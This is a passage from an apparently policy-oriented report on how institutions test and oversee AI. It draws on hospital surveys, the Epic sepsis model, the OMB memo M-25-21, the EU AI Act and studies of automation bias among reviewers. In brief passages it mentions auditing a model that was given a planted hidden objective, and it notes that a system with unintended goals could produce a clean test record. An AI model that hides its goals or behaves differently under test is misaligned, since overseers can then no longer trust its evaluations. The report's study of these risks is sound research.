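An institution that hopes to avoid most of this work by having a second model check the first may be too optimistic, because both models can fail on the same hard claims. Littlewood and Strigini explain this using experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Some inputs are harder than others, so the programs tend to fail together. If two models are each wrong about 1% of claims and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same claim only once in 10,000. If all the mistakes fall among the hardest tenth of claims, where each model is wrong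 10% of the time, and are otherwise unrelated, both will be wrong once in 1,000 claims. The second model still helps, but both models are wrong together ten times as often as the first calculation suggests. Two models trained on the same caseworkers' decisions could be wrong together even more often.

#### Formal proof

For some parts of a system, proof can replace testing. Programmers could surround the agency's model with a small conventional program that blocks any payment above $5,000 and sends a caseworker every refusal of a paper application. They could then prove that the program does this whatever the model returns. The proof would cover all possible claims and still hold whenever the model is retrained, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

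Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the description can be wrong. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Better tools for finding and checking proofs reduce the risk of a faulty proof but don't help with writing the description. Nobody can prove that a model pays everyone who is too ill to work without first defining "too ill to work" in terms a computer can check, and an agency with such a definition might not need a learned system.

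#### Looking inside

Interpretability research could in principle give a reason to expect the same behaviour in cases nobody has tried, which testing does not, and it has had some success. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. Their technique gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

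In another experiment that year, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. This is encouraging evidence that inspecting a model's internals can reveal a planted problem, although the successful teams also used the training data and ordinary questioning.

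At the benefits agency, such methods might reveal that a model relied heavily on the type of form, and testers would then know to check paper applications. That finding could be more useful than another 100,000 random tests. Showing that a model contains nothing harmful is much harder, because a search can fail if testers look for the wrong thing. Fujimoto and Benz noted that such evidence does not yet convince every expert.

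### What each side could accept

People who expect institutions to keep control would accept evidence that already exists for some systems. They think the agency should compare the model with its caseworkers on current claims, expand its use in stages and redo a random sample by hand every year. In their view, the agency doesn't need to rule out a one-in-a-billion failure if the software around the model limits the damage and someone can reverse it.

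Researchers who fear gradual disempowerment could accept the same results for the model's first year of use and still worry about its tenth. They would want the agency to repeat the test then, using an answer key from people who had decided the claims without seeing the model's output. A good score would reassure them about the model, and they would worry less about the agency if it could still produce such a key. No test of one model could settle their larger claim about economies and states.

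A clean test record is least reassuring to people who worry about misaligned systems, because a system with unintended goals might also produce one. They need evidence that does not depend on the system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Inspectors might provide it by first showing that their methods reliably find hidden goals in trials where they do not know which models have them, and then applying those methods to the real system. Until then, a proof that the system cannot release payments or alter records without permission would be more useful than testing it on thousands more claims.

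Critics of unaccountable companies and managers would ask who ran the test and who pays if it was wrong. They could accept a result from an outside examiner who chose the test claims, published the error rates for each group of claimants and had access to every new version. If the supplier promised no more than ten wrong refusals in a million, its contract could require it to compensate everyone wrongly refused and pay a penalty for each wrong refusal above that limit.

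## How much testing institutions do before and after they adopt AI

Institutions that buy AI decide how much time and money to spend testing it, unless a law or regulator decides for them. The best figures on how much they test come from American hospitals, which answer a national survey about their software every year.

### What hospitals report

The survey covered predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of getting worse or missing an appointment. Paige Nong and colleagues studied the answers of 2,425 hospitals from 2023. About 65% of them used predictive models, according to a University of Minnesota summary. Of those, 61% had checked the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning that a model works less well for some groups of patients than for others. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports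 that hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that used models supplied with their record-keeping software. Richer hospitals and those belonging to larger groups also tested more often.

Testing became more thorough the following year. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,587 hospitals that used predictive models in 2024.

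| What hospitals checked | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Only some models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Performance after adoption | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said that they tested nothing. But about one in six respondents did not know whether anyone was monitoring the models in use, even though the survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's software, usually the chief information officer.

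The figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. Only 51% of the hospitals invited took part, and nobody verified their answers. A hospital could say it had evaluated a model whether it had looked through 50 old records or run the model silently on 50,000 patients.

They also cover an older kind of AI than the one hospitals are now adopting fastest. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. The study measured adoption, not testing, and the 71% does not cover these tools. They are also harder to check, because there is no single correct note for a consultation.

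### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as an example of a tool that failed outside its internal tests. Epic's software holds the patient records of more than half of American hospitals, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outsiders published a large test of how well it worked.

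Epic reported that the model's accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, was between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model would get 1, and a coin toss would get 0.5.

In June 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported a score of 0.63 on 38,455 stays in their own hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so doctors would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model found only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

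The two scores differ largely because Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated each one from when a doctor acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies, and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had intervened. Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had overlooked two published studies of it, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. But when a later study gave the model only data from before patients had received any treatment or tests, it did no better than chance, as the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early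 sepsis detection* (2024) reports.

A hospital could have discovered this by reviewing about 300 stays. At Michigan, about 20 of those would have involved sepsis, and the model would have missed about 13 of them. With that result, a hospital could be 95% confident that the model was missing at least 40% of cases. If a doctor took half an hour to review each record, the test would take 150 hours. Most hospitals using the model either did not look for the failure or did not publish what they found.

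Epic started work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it the following year. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a model with a new definition of sepsis, taken from an international consensus. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The model's performance scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with Epic's own figures, and it beat the old version at every site. But when it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. To catch that 60%, one health system needed an alarm threshold of 14 out of 100 and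 another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected.

The correction was real but slow. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version. Adoption also came before testing again, as 731 hospitals were using the new version by then, six months before this study appeared.

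Epic's other models have generally done better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 independent studies of the company's tools. A model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate scored 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. Three others scored lower than Epic had reported, including one meant to identify patients near the end of life, which scored 0.76 instead of 0.89. According to TechTarget, Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first generation of models.

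### Testing by government agencies

Unlike hospitals, American federal agencies have been ordered to test AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo requires agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. According to the National Law Review, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as someone's rights, privacy or safety.

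Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system for harm, train the staff who use it, arrange human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to document that they were doing this, and must publish any waivers they grant themselves, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They must stop using high-impact systems that do not comply. If the benefits agency were a US federal agency, its model would clearly fall under the memo.

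The deadline was 3 April 2026. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet it. Some had met the requirements and others were still finishing. A few appeared to have missed the deadline altogether, and some had reclassified systems so that the requirements no longer applied.

Reclassification can be legitimate, since an agency may have been too cautious the first time. It is also the easiest way to comply, because the agency changes a label instead of running a test. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office told agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably fell outside the high-impact category. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that a month later the inspector general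 of the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small companies, said the agency needed to classify its high-impact uses better.

The definition can miss passive loss of control. Suppose the benefits agency bought its model as an aid, and caseworkers read every file and made up their own minds. Its lawyers could reasonably say that the caseworkers' reading was the principal basis for each decision. If the caseworkers then gradually stopped reading the files, the model would become the principal basis without anyone deciding that it should, and the label would be out of date.

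In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit directly examined nine algorithms that public bodies were using, instead of relying on what the agencies believed about them. Only three met all its basic requirements. Nine algorithms are too few to estimate a rate for the whole government, and some of them were simple.

### Why adopters test so little

Lack of money is part of the explanation. The market-research firm Black Book Research surveyed 182 hospital leaders in autumn 2025 and found that the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its budget for software quality or safety on overseeing AI (Advisory Board, 2025). Large health systems planned to spend 6.8% and small hospitals 2.3%. Skilled staff are scarce too. In October 2026 an official at the US Department of Agriculture said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person involved in the department's AI work (Will, 2026). The cuts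 probably also leave few people free to test the AI.

Small institutions can rely on larger ones' test results for some products, but one hospital's results for the sepsis model were a poor guide to how it performed even at partner hospitals. Patel and colleagues report that the original version's scores at nine hospitals in one network ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

Suppliers also keep information to themselves. In the Black Book survey, 80% of hospital leaders said that without formal procedures for overseeing AI, they found it difficult to verify suppliers' claims. Wong and colleagues cite a video call with two Epic employees as their source for the company's own test results on its new sepsis model. Epic does give its customers full details of how it developed the model, so a supplier that withholds information from the public may still share it with buyers. Other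 buyers get less information. The benefits agency might send its claims to the supplier's computers and receive only "approve" or "refuse", under a contract that forbids it to examine the model or publish any test of it.

When a model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can also change it without telling anyone. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions about prime numbers in March and June 2023, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A customer who relied in June on a test from March would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy on such questions. Suppliers often let customers stay on a fixed version, which avoids the problem until the supplier retires that version.

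Even an institution with money, staff and full access may lack correct answers to test against. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested Epic's new model on 198,494 visits to a group of Massachusetts hospitals, using three standard definitions of sepsis. Among the same patients, 2,366 cases met one definition and 5,832 met another. The model's predictions were the same each time, but its score was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on the definition, and a supplier could truthfully advertise the highest. Wong and colleagues had a related difficulty. Their definition counted only patients whom doctors had tested and treated for infection, so a case of sepsis that both the doctor and the model missed did not count as a mistake.

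The benefits agency has this problem with its old files. If caseworkers wrongly refused widows for years, a model that repeated those refusals would score higher against the files than one that correctly approved the widows' claims.

Relying on an AI system can make it harder to test. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run the old and new sepsis models silently at the same time, so that neither could influence the doctors whose decisions were used to judge the models. They could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. This dependence was modest, since doctors can diagnose sepsis without the software, but it was enough to rule out the best test.

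Finally, testing may be nobody's particular job. In 2024, 74% of hospitals told Chang and colleagues that more than one group was accountable for evaluating their models, and about a quarter named four. Having several groups check a model is good practice in banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each have a defined role. Without defined roles, each group can assume that another has tested the model.

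### Institutions that tested and held back

Some institutions test AI before they adopt it. Dutta and colleagues ran the new sepsis model in shadow mode, without using it to guide care, for almost six months before their hospitals considered adopting it. They found that at a setting that caught 82% of cases, doctors would have to examine about nine patients for each one with sepsis. Their hospitals could then decide whether the warning was worth the extra work, unlike hospitals that had switched on the first version without testing it.

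Amsterdam went further and abandoned a system called Smart Check, which it had developed to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate for possible errors or fraud. Early tests showed that the model was biased against some groups, including people without Dutch nationality. The developers adjusted it, and in 2023 the city tried it on real applications. This time it was biased against other groups, and the city dropped the project. Amsterdam lost the money it had already spent, but its caseworkers were still doing the job, so it could stop without disrupting anyone's payments.

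Such cases may be fairly common. In the Black Book survey, 70% of hospital leaders said that at least one of their AI pilots had failed because of badly chosen measures of success, gaps in the data or a poor fit with how staff worked. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this. Failed pilots show that many hospitals run trials and that trials can give unwelcome results. They are weaker evidence about hidden errors, because staff notice immediately when software disrupts their work, but a model that misses two thirds of sepsis cases can run for years without complaint.

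Institutions also withdraw systems after adopting them. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that Epic's first sepsis model sent so many alerts that some hospitals turned it off, while doctors elsewhere learned to ignore it.

### What the law requires

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of the most capable AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices. Existing laws put more duties on the companies that develop AI than on the institutions that use it.

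The EU's AI Act is the broadest law requiring such testing. It classes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits as "high-risk". A company that sells such a system must test it before sale against measures chosen in advance, state its accuracy in the instructions and keep monitoring it afterwards. For benefits software, the company can assess and certify its own compliance. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial change, but changes it planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial, so yearly retraining might not require another assessment.

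An agency that uses the system has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight, monitor how the system performs, and suspend it if it appears dangerous. If the agency controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. A public body must also assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. The Act does not require the agency to measure the system's accuracy on the claims the agency handles. The benefits agency could therefore obey the law and still miss its model's error with paper applications.

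These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large developers of the most capable AI models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Every customer could benefit, because an outside auditor may find problems that a developer would rather not publish. But the audits cover only the developer, so they will not show whether a hospital in Chicago has connected one of those models to the wrong records, or whether the model summarises elderly patients' complaints badly.

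M-25-21 comes closest to filling this gap because it requires the agency using a system to test it. But it applies only to the federal government and lets agencies decide which of their systems are high-impact. It is also a memo, so a new administration can replace it, as the current one replaced its predecessor's.

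## Whether people keep checking systems that are usually right

An institution that has tested a system poorly relies on people to catch the system's mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often fails. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and an operator watched the displays and stepped in if something went wrong.

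Designers automated these jobs because they considered operators unreliable, but they left operators the tasks they did not know how to automate, including monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators keep a log of readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

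Operators also had to take over in an emergency. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may run it no better than a beginner. Yet an emergency demands more skill than usual, because the plant is behaving strangely. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills.

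She also argued that when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff, an employee who is supposed to judge those decisions has "an impossible task". The benefits agency's reviewers have an easier task, because they can compare each refusal with the law.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Bainbridge reported no experiment, but psychologists soon tested similar ideas. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

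After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught these failures very efficiently in both conditions. Complacency therefore seems to depend on whether people have other work to do as well as on whether the machine's reliability varies. A reviewer who has to close 25 files a day is more like the participants with other tasks than those who only monitored.

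*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events that called for a response, such as pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers warned these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six other times.

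| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |

Psychologists call it an omission error when a person misses something the machine did not report, and a commission error when a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. The students made both kinds of error even though they underestimated how reliable the aid was. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

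The aid improved overall performance, so a manager who looked only at the total would have good reason to keep it. But students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. The benefits agency's model might likewise make fewer mistakes than the old caseworkers did, while the agency's reviewers miss many of those that remain.

Students taking part for course credit had little at stake. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through similar situations in a flight simulator, and the pilots made errors too. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to remember seeing warning signs that had not been there. An agency therefore cannot find out how well its reviewers check files just by asking the reviewers.

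### When it makes sense to stop checking

A sensible reviewer can have good reason to stop checking when errors are rare. If a check takes $2 of her time and a missed error costs $500, the average check prevents $5 of losses when one file in 100 contains an error, but only 50 cents when one in 1,000 does. The break-even point is one in 250, or one in 125 if she notices only half the errors in the files she opens.

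By the rule of three, a reviewer who finds no errors in 750 files can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 250. If she then stops checking, she is responding reasonably to the evidence, but she also stops collecting it. The supplier might later retrain the model and push the error rate up to one in 50, and she would have no way of knowing. Each check would now prevent an average of $10 in losses, five times its cost.

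Other machines often give warning when they fail. As Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) point out in *Autonomy by Design*, a radiologist can see when a patient has moved during a scan, and pilots learn what to do when each warning light comes on. But users of an AI system often cannot tell when a case is unlike those in its training data, and a wrong refusal from the agency's model looks just like a correct one.

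The institution can solve this problem more easily than the reviewer can. For every 100,000 files, it could pay someone $2,000 to check 1,000 chosen at random, which is two cents for each of the 100,000. The sample would contain about one error at the old error rate and about 20 at the new one. But while the model is working well, each check still costs more than it saves, so a manager looking for savings could easily cut the checks.

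Whether checking is worth the cost also depends on whose losses the institution counts. At the benefits agency, having a reviewer read a file costs about $11, and a wrongful refusal costs the claimant $4,000. If the agency counted the claimant's loss, reading files would be worth the cost whenever the model wrongly refused more than about one claimant in 370. It wrongly refuses about one in 33. But if the agency counts only its own loss of $200 in appeals and paperwork, reading files is worth the cost only when the model wrongly refuses more than one claimant in 18. The agency could then save money by checking less, while its claimants would lose far more than it saved.

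### Professionals who receive wrong advice

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

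These are large effects in trained people doing a familiar task. But the suggestions were simulated, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a real product that gave wrong advice 30% of the time. The experiment can't show how radiologists would respond to a system that was wrong once in 500 scans. They might learn to trust it more, or find its rare mistakes easier to spot.

Doctors using language models have shown a similar weakness. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious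 errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the physicians who received error-free recommendations.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether unreliable advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

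People also check less when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They were less likely to correct a wrong figure if doing so required extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The agency could create the same problem if its software let reviewers confirm a refusal with one click but required a written justification to overturn it.

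Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. The mammogram experiment shows that expertise does not always prevent automation bias, but studies of online workers probably exaggerate the problem.

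*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance for pathologists. The trial found only 32 observations (0.6%) in which accuracy fell after the pathologist saw the AI's answer. In 12 of these, the pathologist had clearly adopted an AI error. The low rate is good for patients, but it does not measure how well the pathologists checked the AI. That also depends on how many errors the AI made, since adopting 12 errors out of 600 would be a far better record than adopting 12 out of 15.

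### Distrust and teamwork

People sometimes trust machines too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, because they had seen it make mistakes. This was true even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. People also commonly abandon automation because of false alarms, as with the doctors who learned to ignore Epic's sepsis alerts.

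Distrust can limit automation bias, but it does not necessarily make people better at checking. For example, a doctor who starts ignoring every alert does not get better at telling which ones are right.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make wary employees overconfident in AI, but this survey experiment used members of the public and did not test such courses.

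Human oversight is supposed to make a person and a machine together more reliable than the machine alone, but recent medical trials only partially support this. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials with better results. In the 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In the 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs, but doctors and AI together still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

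In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve on that better performer when it was the person, and to fall short of it when it was the AI. This suggests that human reviewers will add less as AI improves. But most such experiments measure average accuracy, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth employing if she stops a payment run that would have emptied the agency's account.

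### Whether skills fade

Reviewers need to be able to do the job themselves to correct a system. The best-known evidence that AI might weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed in the three months before the introduction with those the same doctors performed without AI in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma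 in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of those examined without AI afterwards.

The study was observational, so another change over those months could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill the doctors had practised for almost 28 years on average. They may have kept the ability but looked less carefully when the AI was off. *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre España, 2025) quotes an outside expert who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

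A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error excludes a relative fall as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different growths. The results for beginners are less informative because three of the seven performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the final phase.

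The evidence from colonoscopy is therefore mixed. It also comes from doctors who never stopped doing the procedure, whereas a benefits reviewer might go years without deciding a claim from scratch. Some of the research that Buijsman and colleagues review is closer to the reviewer's situation. Auditors who had mainly worked with decision-support software were worse at audit tasks than similarly experienced auditors who had not. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to work unaided. In another study, students who were given AI prompts wrote good feedback on each other's work, but their comments became shorter and more generic once the prompts were gone.

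Losing a skill does not always matter. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer might reasonably give up some ability to write code alone if she writes better code with AI. But at the benefits agency, no one can tell whether the model is right without the caseworkers' skill, and losing that skill would also make the model harder to replace.

### What keeps people checking

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka tried this in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they had to. She taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

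The students who had learned about the errors followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 among those told only that they could check. Ordering students to check had no reliable effect, and neither did the prompt or the presence of a partner. None of the measures reduced omission errors. Training might help the agency's reviewers question a refusal in front of them, but it would help less with catching mistakes in files the model never marks as doubtful.

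Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable for how they used the automation made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely to feel responsible, so this does not show that an agency can make its reviewers more careful by threatening them with blame.

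Explanations of an AI system's advice help people catch its errors only in some circumstances. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. If the model pointed to the line on a payslip that put a claimant over the income limit, a reviewer could check it in seconds, but three paragraphs of fluent legal reasoning might persuade her without giving her anything to check.

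Airport security software inserts pictures of guns and knives into X-ray images of luggage, partly because people often miss things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that volunteers searching for objects in images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If the agency similarly planted one wrong refusal in every 50 files, reviewers would each see about 110 a year, and managers could measure how many each reviewer caught.

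Bainbridge thought that making a computer fail more often on purpose would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. The agency could reduce this problem by revealing each planted error as soon as the reviewer had decided. But reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors, and the agency cannot plant kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

A more promising method is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. It would also give the reviewers practice in deciding claims. Bainbridge suggested something similar for plant operators, who might run the plant by hand for part of each shift. But this method takes longer, since the agency's 20 reviewers can read 110,000 files a year but decide only 44,000 claims from scratch. Bainbridge also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance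 worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. The agency could limit the extra work by using this method only for a random sample of claims.

The newest approach directs people's attention to the cases that need it most. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing three other AI models' confidence in its advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The physicians had a better idea of when to be careful, but they were now relying on a traffic light that would be green if all four models made the same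 mistake.

### Rules that require human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions explicitly. An institution that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

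These requirements address several of the right problems. Separate confirmation is more demanding than having two people watch the same screen, which did not help Skitka's students. But an agency could train its reviewers, give them the power to overrule the model and still not know how many of the model's mistakes they catch. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, argues that regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when to. It proposes a legal requirement for people to demonstrate that they can override a system and to practise regularly without it.

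In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems. A government can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

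Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. The benefits agency would have to run an experiment with planted errors before signing the contract, and publish how many the reviewers caught.

Despite his criticism, the agency may still have reason to keep its reviewers. If they read 110,000 random files a year, they would see about 3,300 wrongful refusals. Even if they caught only a tenth of these, they would save 330 claimants a total of $1.3 million, slightly more than the reviewers cost. But the agency would still wrongly refuse about 29,700 people a year, and the minister could truthfully tell parliament that it had human oversight.

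## How long errors lasted in earlier automated systems

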